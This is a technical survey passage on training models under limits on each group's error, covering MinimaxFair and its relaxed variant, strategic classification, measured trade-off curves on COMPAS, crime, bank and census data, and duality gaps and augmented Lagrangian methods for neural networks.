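The one-parameter example has no finite optimal multiplier at γ_min = 1. The learner's best response is θ = (0.1 + λ_B)/(1 + λ_B), which approaches but never reaches 1 as the multiplier λ_B grows. Group B's error therefore stays above the limit by (0.9/(1 + λ_B))², and the multiplier rises in every round.

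With a step size of 10, λ_B is about 28 after 1,000 rounds and about 290 after a million. It grows roughly as the cube root of the number of rounds, so λ_B/(ηT) still shrinks towards zero. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture exceeds the limit by only 0.0028, but its overall error is about 0.92, while any model that meets the limit has an overall error of at least 1. The trade-off curve is vertical at this point, so a tiny violation comes with a large difference in overall error.

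The convergence proof compares the mixture with a model that meets the limit, so it does not require a finite optimal multiplier. Such a model exists at γ_min, so the corrected guarantees still hold there. Bounds that rely on Slater's condition don't apply at γ_min, because no model has a worst-group error strictly below it.

### When no model meets the limit

When γ is below γ_min, the multipliers grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the developer sets γ = 0.20 in the three-model example, at least one group exceeds the limit by 0.02 or more on average across rounds, because every mixture has a worst-group error of at least 0.22. With a step size of 10, the largest multiplier is therefore at least 0.2T after T rounds, or 200 after 1,000 rounds.

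The algorithm still returns a mixture, and the output doesn't indicate that it failed. Here the mixture approaches about 15% h2 and 85% h3, with errors of 0.205 on A and 0.223 on B. A developer who checked the group errors would see that both exceed 0.20, but might think the algorithm needed more time.

The learner's score is a lower bound on V(γ), and overall error cannot exceed 1, so a score above 1 proves that no randomised model meets the limit. When the learner picks h3 in this example, its score is 0.22 + 0.02(λ_A + λ_B), which exceeds 1 within 200 rounds, once the multipliers sum to more than 39. The proof requires an exact learner, because a poor training run could also produce a high score.

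Diana and colleagues avoid unreachable limits by running MinimaxFair first and using the worst-group error of its mixture as their estimate of γ_min. This estimate cannot be below the true γ_min on the training data, so some model always meets a limit set at the estimate. But the estimate can be too high. In the earlier run of 139 rounds, it was 0.242, and a developer who started there would miss the steep part of the trade-off curve between 0.22 and 0.24.

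For yes-or-no predictions under 0/1 loss, a limit of 0.5 or higher is feasible if the class contains both the "always yes" and "always no" models. Kearns and colleagues point out that choosing between these two models with equal probability gives everyone an expected error of 0.5.

### Limits on false positives or false negatives

Sometimes one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A false positive is a prediction of 1 for someone whose true outcome is 0, such as a defendant wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. Diana and colleagues adapt the algorithm to limit each group's false-positive rate while minimising overall error.

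Let G_k⁰ be the members of group k whose true outcome is 0. The group's false-positive rate is its average 0/1 loss over G_k⁰, so only those members get extra weight:

w_i = 1/n + Σ λ_k/|G_k⁰|, summed over the sets G_k⁰ that contain person i.

The regulator's update is the same as before, except that it uses the false-positive rate instead of the group error. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 100 members of group B, 60 of whom would not reoffend, and λ_B = 0.6. Each of those 60 people has a weight of 0.001 + 0.6/60 = 0.011, and each of the 40 who would reoffend has a weight of 0.001.

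The minimax problem is trivial for false positives. A model that predicts 0 for everyone has no false positives in any group, so γ_min is zero and there is no need to run MinimaxFair. The constrained problem is still worth solving, because this model is wrong about everyone who would reoffend. A limit above zero allows some false positives in exchange for fewer mistakes overall. The same reasoning applies to false negatives, with a model that predicts 1 for everyone.

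A limit on one kind of mistake doesn't control the other. In the example, the constant model has an error of 0.40 on group B, all of it false negatives. A developer who cares about both kinds can set a limit on each for every group, with a separate multiplier for each limit, but the two limits may conflict. Predicting 0 for everyone with probability q, and 1 for everyone otherwise, gives every group a false-positive rate of 1 − q and a false-negative rate of q. Any two limits that add up to at least 1 are therefore feasible. Whether stricter pairs are feasible depends on how well the models can predict.

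The paper's accompanying code, Amazon Science's *MinimaxFair*, supports both rates as well as squared, log and 0/1 loss. Its model classes range from linear regression to small neural networks. The regulator needs only the group errors of each trained model, so the same loop works with any learner that accepts weights.

### Convex losses and standard solvers

When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, a developer can solve the constrained problem without the game. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, note that minimising overall loss under a limit on each group's loss is then a convex problem, which standard tools such as the Python package CVXPY can solve. Linear regression with squared loss and logistic regression with log loss both meet this condition. In the one-parameter example with a limit of 1.04, a solver would return θ = 0.8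 in one call, without building a mixture.

Requiring equal losses does not allow this shortcut, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Khalili and colleagues give the example of x² and 2x² − x, which are both convex, although the first minus the second is x − x², which is concave. Their algorithm for two groups solves a series of convex problems, each minimising one group's loss subject to a limit on the other's. After each step, it compares the minimised loss with the limit and adjusts the limit by bisection until the two match. The proof of exact equality assumes that the losses are strictly convex and that, under the model that minimises either group's loss, that group's loss is no higher than the other's.

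Khalili and colleagues also object to randomised models, because a mixture can meet a requirement on average while giving some probability to models that violate it. In the three-model example, the exact solution at γ = 0.23 uses h2 for half of all predictions, even though h2 alone has an error of 0.24 on group B. A convex solver returns a single model that meets the limit on the training data.

In these cases too, the developer can get a single model from the game by averaging the parameters of the trained models. As with linear models under squared loss, no group's loss is higher under the averaged model than under the mixture. The game is also more flexible than a solver because it requires only a routine for weighted training, not a loss written as a convex function of the parameters. A developer who already has a good training routine for a very large data set may prefer to call it repeatedly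 rather than use a solver.

### When people change their features

Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian extended the constrained problem to strategic classification, where people change their features in response to the model to get a favourable decision. For instance, someone might open a new account to raise their credit score. The groups are disjoint and may face different costs for changing their features. A favourable decision is worth 1, so people change their features if that gets them approved at a cost below 1. The developer knows these costs and measures each group's error after the changes.

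Randomised models cause a new problem when applicants can raise their scores in response to the lender's rule. Suppose that a lender will use a cut-off score of 60 or 80 with equal probability, and that approval is worth 1 to an unqualified applicant with a score of 55, who can reach 60 at a cost of 0.7 but can't afford to reach 80. If the lender announces only the probabilities, reaching 60 gives the applicant a half chance of approval, which is not worth 0.7. The applicant therefore does nothing, and the lender correctly refuses the loan, so the error is 0. If the lender instead draws the cut-off first and announces it, the applicant reaches 60 when that is the cut-off and is wrongly approved, but is still refused when the cut-off is 80. The errors are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A mixture's error is therefore no longer the average of its components' errors, and the duality argument fails.

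Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian restore the average by having the developer draw one model and publish it before anyone responds. This weakens the limit's guarantee in practice because everyone faces the same draw. At γ = 0.23, an equal mixture of h2 and h3 would have an even chance of leaving group B with an error of 0.24 for as long as the published model stays in use.

Their algorithm first runs a version of MinimaxFair to estimate γ_min, then sets the limit a chosen amount above it. Like the algorithm for bounded group loss, it loosens the limit a little further, here by ε, to allow for sampling error. The rest follows MinimaxFairRelaxed, except for the cap of B = 4/ε on the sum of the multipliers. The number of rounds is

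T = ((4/ε) × (8/ε² + G))²,

where G is the number of groups. With enough data from the smallest group, the output's overall error is within ε of the best at the chosen limit, and its worst-group error is at most 3ε above that limit.

The paper summarises the number of calls to the learner as O(G²) for a fixed tolerance, or O(G²/ε⁶) when the tolerance ε varies. For two groups and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 66 billion calls. Going from two groups to four adds only about 0.1%, because the number of groups, G, is much smaller than 8/ε² = 3,200. The G² growth dominates only when there are thousands of groups or the tolerance is much looser.

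For some simpler cost functions, the same paper avoids both randomisation and multipliers. One cut-off per group then describes the best classifier, and the algorithm tries every combination of cut-offs that could make a difference on the data. For n people in G groups, there are (n + 1)^G combinations, which is 90,000 for 299 people in two groups but about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ for 7,164 people in four. The game is slow in theory, but its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of groups.

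The experiments covered crime rates, reoffending, credit risk and heart failure. No exact learner was available, so the researchers trained an ordinary linear classifier and made its cut-off stricter to allow for people manipulating their features. They compared this with a simpler method that trained the models as if nobody would manipulate their features, then shifted every model by the average amount that people could change them.

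In the minimax version, the two methods performed similarly on most of the data when every group could change its features equally. When smaller groups could change theirs more, the simpler method's worst-group error rose to about 2.2 times that of the new algorithm on the heart data, 1.4 times on the credit data and 1.2 times on the reoffending data.

For the constrained version, the researchers tried 20 limits on each data set, from the estimated minimax value up to 0.5, and averaged eight runs at each. Their method usually had the better trade-off between overall and worst-group error. But changing the limit produced only a narrow range of models for every method, so these experiments give little evidence that a looser limit would have lowered overall error much.

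## 2020–2021: What the first measured trade-off curves showed

In the original experiments, Diana and colleagues found trade-offs on three public data sets, and they used two more data sets for other tests. These trade-offs were clearer than those in the 2024 experiments on strategic classification, where changing the limit made little difference.

| Data | Records | Features | Groups | What they measured |
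|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 places | 133 | race | trade-off curve |
| COMPAS | 4,904 people | 9 | race and sex | trade-off curve for false positives, comparison with equal errors |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 customers | 48 | occupation | trade-off curve |
| Seoul bike rentals | 8,760 hours | 19 | season | comparison with equal errors, held-out test |
| Internet traffic | 50,790 connections | 112 | protocol | held-out test |

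### Tracing a curve

One run of MinimaxFair gives both ends of the trade-off curve. Its first round is ordinary training, so the first model's worst-group error is γ_max. The final mixture's worst-group error is the estimate of γ_min. Diana and colleagues then ran MinimaxFairRelaxed at selected limits between these two values, plotted each mixture's overall error against its worst-group error, and joined the points with straight lines.

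A developer can reach every point on those lines by mixing the models at the two ends of each line. The true curve for the training data therefore lies on or below the drawn one, and the gap can be large if the limits are far apart. In the three-model example, five evenly spaced limits would be 0.22, 0.265, 0.31, 0.355 and 0.40. The line between the first two points gives an overall error of 0.181 at a limit of 0.24, but h2 achieves 0.132 at that limit. Placing more of the limits near γ_min makes it easier to find a steep stretch there.

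Diana and colleagues also plotted the path of each run. After each round, the models trained so far form a mixture, so a single run produces a series of usable models between the ordinary one and the one that meets the limit.

### Crime rates in 1,594 communities

The first curve came from a linear regression that predicted communities' rates of violent crime. Communities were grouped by the race with the most residents. Overall error fell as the limit rose, by less with each increase, as the theory predicts. The text describes this shape but doesn't give the overall errors, so it doesn't show how much relaxing the limit slightly would reduce them.

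The paper does give some group errors. The model with the lowest overall error reportedly had a mean squared error of 0.3 for mostly Black communities and 0.005 for mostly white ones, but the 0.3 is probably a misprint. Minimax training brought the worst group's error to just under 0.02, so that model's overall error was also below 0.02. The starting model's overall error can't be higher than that, because it has the lowest overall error of any model.

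An error of 0.3 on one group is hard to reconcile with this ceiling. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian list group sizes of 1,572, 219, 88 and 115 for the full set of 1,994 communities. If the 1,594 communities had similar proportions, an error of 0.3 on the group of 219 would add 0.033 to overall error, which is already over the ceiling. On the group of 115 it would add 0.017, and the mostly white communities would add another 0.004, for a total of 0.021, which is also too high. The group of 88 is small enough, but crime rates in the data set run from 0 to 1, so even a model that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have a squared error of at most 0.25, below the 0.3 in question.

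The correct figure is probably 0.03, which would mean that minimax training cut the worst-group error by about a third. With the printed figure, the cut would be more than 90%.

Each group in this experiment is a set of communities, and each community counts equally regardless of its population. A limit on the error for mostly Black communities does not protect Black residents of other communities.

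### False positives on COMPAS

The clearest published case of a slightly looser limit producing a sizeable drop in overall error comes from the COMPAS data. Diana and colleagues limited each group's false-positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest within two years who were flagged as likely reoffenders. Ordinary training gave a worst-group rate of about 0.37. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.05 reduced overall error from 0.44 to 0.39.

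Each point of slack therefore lowered overall error by about one point. The rest of the curve must be flatter. In the comparison with equal errors, one model had an error of about 0.325 or less on every group in the same data, so ordinary training should bring overall error down to 0.325 or less. If overall error ends up close to 0.325, the first 0.05 of slack gives about two fifths of the total gain, although it covers less than a seventh of the distance to 0.37.

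The curve is steep at first because, when the limit on the worst group's error is low, the model flags only the people it rates most likely to be arrested again, and most of those flags are right. As the limit rises, the model flags less certain cases, and each extra flag reduces overall error by less.

A limit of 0 forces the model to predict no new arrest for almost everyone, so its error of 0.44 is roughly the share of people who had one, or about 2,160 of the 4,904. At a limit of 0.05, the model makes about 245 fewer mistakes. Since it can wrongly flag up to 137 people, it must correctly flag between 245 and 382 to achieve that reduction. It still misses at least four in five of the people with a new arrest.

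These numbers are weaker evidence about limits on group error. The tightest limit on false positives selects a nearly useless model, so even a small relaxation can reduce overall error a lot, whereas the tightest limit on group error selects a minimax model, which may already predict well. For limits on group error, the text gives the shapes of two curves but not a pair of overall errors from which to measure the gain from a small relaxation.

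The starting point of 0.44 is also too high because of an error in the data. ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the records, followed arrests only until the end of March 2016, so it could not observe anyone screened after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. The file of 7,214 people therefore includes 998 extra people with new arrests, which raises its two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The instructions for the Amazon Science code include downloading this file.

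Barenstein found that the mistake had little effect on false-positive and false-negative rates. If the model with a limit of 0.05 kept the same error rates at the corrected re-arrest rate, it would beat predicting "no" for everyone by 3 to 4 points instead of 5.

### Bank customers

Diana and colleagues also predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit after a marketing call. They used log loss both to train the models and to update the multipliers, and the resulting curve was convex. The curve had a similar shape when they measured the same models by classification error, although this was not guaranteed.

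Of the three curves, this one is the least likely to be shaped by overfitting, because the model had 48 features and more than 45,000 records to learn from. A rare occupation could still have too few customers to estimate its error reliably.

### Minimax models against equal errors

Requiring every group to have the same error raised the errors for two seasons in the bike data. On COMPAS, it raised every group's error from at most about 0.325 to between 0.38 and 0.39, so the model made about as many mistakes overall as the one with a false-positive limit of 0.05.

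Diana and colleagues concluded that equalising the COMPAS errors required doing worse on every group. This may overstate the harm of equalising them. The models had race and sex among their inputs, so a developer could change a linear classifier's cut-off for one race without affecting the others. If race had been the only grouping, the developer could have started from the minimax model and raised the error for each better-served race to 0.325.

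The experiment enforced equal error by race and sex together, which is harder because extra mistakes for one race also raise the error for men, women or both. But the gap between 0.325 and 0.38 is large enough that some of it may come from the equal-error algorithm or its substitute for an exact learner. The bike comparison avoids this issue because linear regression could solve each weighted problem exactly.

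### Small groups and training data

All three trade-off curves show errors on the training data. This matters most for the crime data, where the smallest group in the full data set has 88 communities, fewer than the regression's 133 features. As training weight moves towards such a group, the regression can fit its communities very closely without learning anything that holds elsewhere. Minimax training gives the most weight to the groups with the highest errors, so the measured errors are probably furthest below the errors on new data where the limit on the worst group's error is tightest.

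The COMPAS model had only 9 features, but its group errors may still depend heavily on the sample. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes individual COMPAS models with "radically different group-specific error rates". When the researchers combined many models, false-positive rates differed between groups by only 1.8% to 3%. They concluded that comparing a few individual models is unreliable. MinimaxFairRelaxed also combines models, but it trains all of them on the same records, so a different sample could still give a different curve.

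The models also used group labels as inputs, so the experiments did not test how well the method works without them. A linear model with these inputs can adjust its predictions for each group separately. Removing the inputs leaves fewer models to choose from, so overall error on the same training data would be the same or higher at each limit. The curve could become steeper or flatter.

### Arrests as a measure of reoffending

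The COMPAS labels record new arrests, so they miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that differences in policing between places therefore affect the labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the term "target variable bias" for cases where the gap between reoffending and re-arrest differs by race.

This bias can make even a perfect model fail a limit on false positives. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, of whom 50 reoffend, and police arrest 40 of the reoffenders in the first group but only 25 in the second. A model that flags exactly the people who reoffend would appear to have 10 false positives among the 60 people not arrested in the first group and 25 among the 75 not arrested in the second, for rates of 17% and 33%. To meet a limit of 0.05, the model would have to stop flagging many people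 who did reoffend.

Other researchers have gone further, advising against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods because results without context could mislead the debate about criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) also lists possible racial bias in the input features and errors in the recorded group labels. It still uses COMPAS to compare its method with an earlier one, but does not offer the results as guidance for the courts. The 2021 curve is best read the same way, as showing how a limit affects errors in predicting the COMPAS labels, and a court could not use it to choose a limit. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a similar point about violent crime, for which arrest is also an imperfect measure.

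### Tests on held-out data

Diana and colleagues held out a quarter of the bike data and a quarter of the internet traffic data to see whether minimax models performed as well on new records.

On the bike data, each of the four seasons had nearly the same error on the training hours as on the held-out hours, both for the final minimax model and for the mixtures from earlier rounds. Those earlier mixtures lie between ordinary and minimax training, so this is indirect evidence that a trade-off curve for these data would also be similar on held-out hours.

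It was an easy test, however. The regression had 19 features and about 6,570 training hours, which left little room for overfitting. The data also cover exactly one year. If the held-out hours were a random sample, most had neighbouring hours from the same day in the training set, so the test does not show how the model would perform the following winter.

The internet traffic task was to separate attacks from normal connections, with connections grouped by network protocol. The worst-group error was 0.0022 in training (TCP connections) and 0.0029 on held-out data (ICMP connections). No group's error differed by more than 0.0013 between the two sets. These differences were generally larger for the ordinary model than for the minimax model, so reweighting did not seem to cause the overfitting.

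The description of these data matches KDD Cup 1999, a well-known intrusion detection dataset. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines* (2022) reports that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records are duplicates. *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) reports that some records appear in both the training and the test data, and that the traffic came from a simulated network. Diana and colleagues kept only a tenth of the records in the larger groups, which would have removed some copies. Unless they removed the rest, many held-out connections were probably identical to ones in the training data.

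Both tests covered only MinimaxFair and used large data sets with no obvious fairness question. They do not show whether the limits in the crime, COMPAS or bank experiments would have held for new communities or people.

### Later measurements on held-out data

Later researchers have tested parts of the trade-off on new data. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained boosted decision trees to predict whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They grouped people by sex and true outcome, so women who earned more than $50,000 formed one group and the remaining women formed another.

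| Training | Worst-group accuracy, training data | Worst-group accuracy, test data | Overall accuracy, training data | Overall accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 86.6% |
| Minimax | 85.2% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 84.1% |

On the test data, minimax training still raised worst-group accuracy by 18.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 points. But the minimax model's worst-group error was 14.8% in training and 22.1% in testing, so a developer who had set a limit of 15% would have met it in training and exceeded it by about 7 points in use. These results also cover only the two ends of the trade-off curve, so they do not show how steep it is near the minimax end.

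Delaney and colleagues' method did better than minimax training on both measures, with 80.5% worst-group accuracy and 84.6% overall accuracy on the test data. It takes a trained model and chooses a separate cut-off for each sex, using validation data not used in training. Minimax training on the original data had therefore not found the best available trade-off for new people. Unlike the minimax model, the method needs each person's sex, recorded or inferred, to make a prediction.

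The study by Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian comes closest to tracing whole curves on held-out data. They held out 30% of each data set and left group labels out of the inputs. The narrow range of models they found is therefore some evidence against large gains from loosening the limit. However, people in their experiments could also change their features, so the study is not a direct replication.

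The researchers averaged eight trials at each limit but plotted only the Pareto curve, which omits any average that another one beats on both overall and worst-group error. A developer who chose one limit in advance could therefore do worse than the curve suggests.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. The heart-failure data cover 299 patients, and the smaller of the two groups has 105. Holding out 30% for testing puts about 32 patients from that group in the test set, so one extra mistake raises the group's error by 3 points in a single trial. A small gain from a looser limit would therefore be hard to tell from chance.

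## 2020–2026: Neural networks and other non-convex models

The guarantees for MinimaxFairRelaxed assume a learner that finds the best model for any set of group weights. Neural network training doesn't meet that assumption. It changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in small steps that each lower the loss on a batch of examples. The steps may end at a network that no small change improves, although a very different network would have a lower loss.

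### A limit on the wrong quantity

Developers usually train neural networks, like other classifiers, on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) uses one even though its goal is the highest worst-group accuracy. Training this way replaces a limit on a group's error with a limit on the group's surrogate loss, usually log loss.

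Suppose the limit on group B's log loss is 0.45. One model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 for every member of the group. It makes no mistakes, but its log loss is 0.51, which exceeds the limit. Another model gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 for 85% of the group and 0.10 for the rest. Its log loss is 0.39, so it meets the limit even though it is wrong for 15% of the group.

A limit on a group's log loss still limits its error rate. With a cut-off at one half, every wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.693, so a group's error rate is at most its log loss divided by 0.693. Keeping log loss below 0.2 therefore keeps the error rate below 29%. Limiting the gap in log loss between groups doesn't limit the gap in their error rates in this way. One group could have a log loss of 0.39 and an error rate of 15%, while another group whose members all got a probability of 0.68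 for the true answer would have the same log loss and an error rate of zero.

Well-developed theory explains when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that this theory covers the objective but does not extend to constraints in general. A model can satisfy the surrogate constraint and still violate the constraint it replaces.

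Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, found that parity penalties did not narrow the accuracy gap between men and women in networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image showing a disease above a random one that doesn't. Ordinary training left an average gap of 0.007 on a validation set. When they applied three such penalties directly to that set, the gap rose slightly, to between 0.008 and 0.010.

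If the regulator instead updates its multipliers with true error rates, it and the learner no longer optimize the same objective, so the convergence proof for their game does not apply.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to the network instead of using penalties during training. The layer moves each batch of predictions to the nearest batch that satisfies a parity constraint, such as equal average predictions for two groups. For yes-or-no decisions, it constrains average scores rather than the decisions, so it too relies on a stand-in. A layer like this could not enforce a limit on group error once the model is in use, because it would need to know the true outcomes.

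### A limit that only a mixture can meet

The group errors that single networks can achieve do not generally form a convex set, so a mixture of networks can meet some limits that none of its components can. Suppose that group A is again 90% of the population and training can produce three networks.

| Network | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
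| n2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| n3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With a limit of 0.25, n1 exceeds the limit on B and n2 exceeds it on A. A mixture that picks n1 three quarters of the time and n2 otherwise meets the limit, with errors of 0.15 on A and 0.25 on B, and its overall error is 0.16. A developer who needs a single network has to use n3, which has an overall error of 0.24. The dual problem's value is 0.16, the same as the mixture's overall error, and the difference of 0.08 between this value and n3's overall error is the *duality gap*.

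Weighted training never finds n3. An equal mixture of n1 and n2 has an error of 0.20 on both groups, so under any weights at least one of those two networks has a lower weighted error than n3. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with two data points and one parameter. At the best parameter value, the larger of the two losses is 0.6, but training with any choice of weights leads to a value where it is 1.0.

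Averaging parameters works for linear models, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks may produce a network with much higher errors than either. Averaging their predicted probabilities is safer, because each group's log loss is then no higher than the average of the two networks' log losses on that group. However, both networks must run for every case.

### Why the last network may break the limit

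As with h2 and h3, a tie between two very different networks keeps the multipliers from settling. When MinimaxFairRelaxed runs on this example with a fixed step size of 1, the learner picks n1 while λ_B is below 0.8. The error of n1 on B is 0.05 above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 a round. At 0.8, n1 and n2 tie. If the learner picks n2, whose error on B is 0.15 below the limit, the multiplier drops to 0.65. Three rounds of n1 bring it back to 0.8, and the cycle repeats.

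The cycle contains n1 and n2 in the right proportions, three to one. But each network breaks the limit for one group, so keeping only the last network breaks the limit no matter when training stops.

Elenter and colleagues recorded this behaviour in a network that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. Their constraints required *counterfactual fairness*, meaning that editing a person's recorded race or gender should barely change predictions on average. After accuracy settled, most of the constraints each failed in 30% to 45% of iterations. At least one failed in 85% of them, so waiting for an iteration that satisfied every constraint would rarely have worked.

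Using the whole mixture is a poor solution for neural networks. A run of 300 rounds produces 300 networks, and the developer would have to store them all and keep them ready for each prediction. Elenter and colleagues add that choosing a network at random makes decisions harder to explain.

In practice, developers usually update the multipliers periodically during a single training run, rather than training the network to completion for each set of multipliers. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, updated them after each pass through the data and got good results, though they note that their convergence guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut.

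### Why the gap shrinks as networks grow richer

Chamon and Ribeiro proved that the duality gap is small if the networks are flexible enough. They analyzed the function that turns features into predictions, rather than the network's parameters. Log loss and squared loss are convex in the prediction, even when they are not convex in the parameters. If the developer could choose any function from a convex set, averaging two functions' predictions would give another function in the set, with losses no higher than the average of their losses. The constrained problem over functions is therefore convex, and it has no duality gap if some function keeps every group's loss strictly below the limit.

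Networks can produce only some of these functions. Suppose that for every function in the set, some network's predictions are always within ν of the function's, and that changing a prediction by ν changes the loss by at most Mν. Let V be the trade-off curve for functions, so that V(γ) is the lowest overall loss they can reach when the worst group's loss is at most γ. The network closest to the best function at the slightly tighter limit γ − Mν meets the original limit γ, and its overall loss is at most V(γ − Mν) + Mν.

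The dual value for networks is at least V(γ), because giving the learner fewer functions to choose from can only raise its lowest score. The gap is therefore at most

V(γ − Mν) − V(γ) + Mν ≤ (1 + Λ)Mν,

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers at the tighter limit, which bounds how steeply V falls between the two limits.

With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, a multiplier of 4.4 gives a bound of 0.054. In the one-parameter example, the multiplier reached 89 just above γ_min. That gives a bound of 0.90, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest at tight limits, where loosening the limit reduces overall error the most.

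A richer class of networks has a smaller ν but needs more data. In Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem, the number of examples needed from each distribution grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. This requirement has the same form as in ordinary learning, so the constraints alone do not make learning fundamentally harder. The theorem assumes bounded losses that are convex in the prediction, which excludes 0/1 loss.

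In their fairness experiment, a network predicted income, and its output had to stay nearly the same when a person's recorded gender changed. An unconstrained network changed its answer for about 8% of test cases, compared with under 1% for the constrained one. Another experiment limited the loss on images altered to fool the network. Neither experiment limited group error.

### From the right value to the right network

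The 2020 bound is on the value of the dual problem, and a network can match that value while badly exceeding the limit. At λ_B = 0.8, n1 scores 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, which equals the dual value, but its error on B is 0.30.

Elenter and colleagues (2024) proved a bound for the networks themselves. For any network with the lowest score at the optimal multipliers, it limits how much the network's value on each constraint can differ from the best function's. The bound is proportional to √ν, so making ν a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller. It also grows with the number of constraints and the size of the multipliers.

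This is because they assume an overall loss that is strongly convex in the predictions, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Only one function can then have the lowest score at given multipliers. A rich class contains a network close to that function, and any network with a similar score must also make similar predictions. Two networks as different as n1 and n2 can tie for the lowest score only if the class has no suitable network between them. The proof also requires that no constraint be redundant at the solution, which is hard to check in advance.

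In their COMPAS experiment, the last network and the random mixture had similar accuracy and similar constraint values. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the researchers made the model richer. Violations can therefore be frequent but small, and a developer might accept the last network after measuring its violations.

Rahimi and colleagues drop the requirement that losses be convex in the prediction, so their theory can cover error rates directly. They show that the multipliers guarantee only the average of the constraint values over several near-optimal models. In the example with n1 and n2, the learner's lowest score rises by 0.05 per unit of λ_B below 0.8 and falls by 0.15 per unit above it. These slopes are B's excess error under n1 and n2, respectively. A mixture of the two networks can have zero excess error, but neither network does on its own.

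If the lowest score has no such corner at the best multipliers, one model is enough. Otherwise, the model may still violate the limit no matter how much data the developer collects. The result applies to kernel methods, which build predictions from similarities between examples, and assumes that training finds the best model in the class. It is therefore more useful for understanding the obstacle than for guaranteeing that a particular network meets the limit.

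### Adding a squared penalty

An older technique from optimisation, the *augmented Lagrangian*, can make n3 the best choice. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, adapted it to constrained learning. Let x_k be group k's error minus the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian adds λ_k x_k to the score. The augmented version adds

λ_k x_k + α x_k²

as long as λ_k + 2αx_k is at least zero, where α is a positive constant. For groups further below the limit, the added amount stays fixed at −λ_k²/(4α), so the learner gains nothing by lowering their errors beyond that point except through overall error.

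With both multipliers at zero and α = 50, the score is 0.12 + 50 × 0.05² = 0.245 for n1, 0.405 for n2 and 0.240 for n3. The learner picks n3, which meets the limit and which it could not have picked under any set of ordinary group weights.

The squared term also steadies the multipliers. During training, group k's extra weight is effectively λ_k + 2αx_k, or zero if that sum is negative. This weight adjusts as soon as the group's error crosses the limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier builds up over several rounds and then overshoots.

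Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has no duality gap under fairly mild conditions, even for non-convex models. But their convergence result assumes that the learner gets ever closer to the best network at each setting, which ordinary gradient training cannot guarantee. The squared term also means that the score is no longer a weighted sum of losses, so the developer can't use an off-the-shelf weighted learner. Rahimi and colleagues object that α needs tuning alongside the multipliers and that the resulting problem can become numerically unstable.

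The researchers tested AL-CoLe on COMPAS with the same counterfactual fairness constraints as in the 2024 work. The multipliers moved more smoothly than under the plain method with identical settings. AL-CoLe's last network was slightly more accurate on held-out data than the plain method's last network and satisfied the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed when the researchers flipped a person's gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. A random mixture of the plain method's networks did about as well as AL-CoLe's last network, so the practical gain was that AL-CoLe needed only one network. That is valuable, but the result comes from one data set, and the experiment did not directly test limits on group error.

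### A benchmark on US Census data

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to train networks under constraints. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraints limited the gap between groups' log losses, so a network could comply by doing worse on the better-served group.

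For Oklahoma, they used 17,917 records, divided people into white and non-white groups, and removed race from the inputs. They trained a small network with two hidden layers using four constrained algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian method used a squared penalty and updated the multipliers from small batches.
- A smoothed version also kept the parameters close to a slowly moving average of their past values.
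- The switching subgradient method lowered the overall loss while the constraint held, and otherwise lowered the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost solved a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowered the loss without moving too far outside the constraint.

For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary training and training with a fixed fairness penalty from the Fairret library. The table shows test-data averages over ten runs. The two fairness columns give the groups' average deviation from their mean, so lower is better.

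| Method | Error rate | Deviation in selection rates | Deviation in equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |
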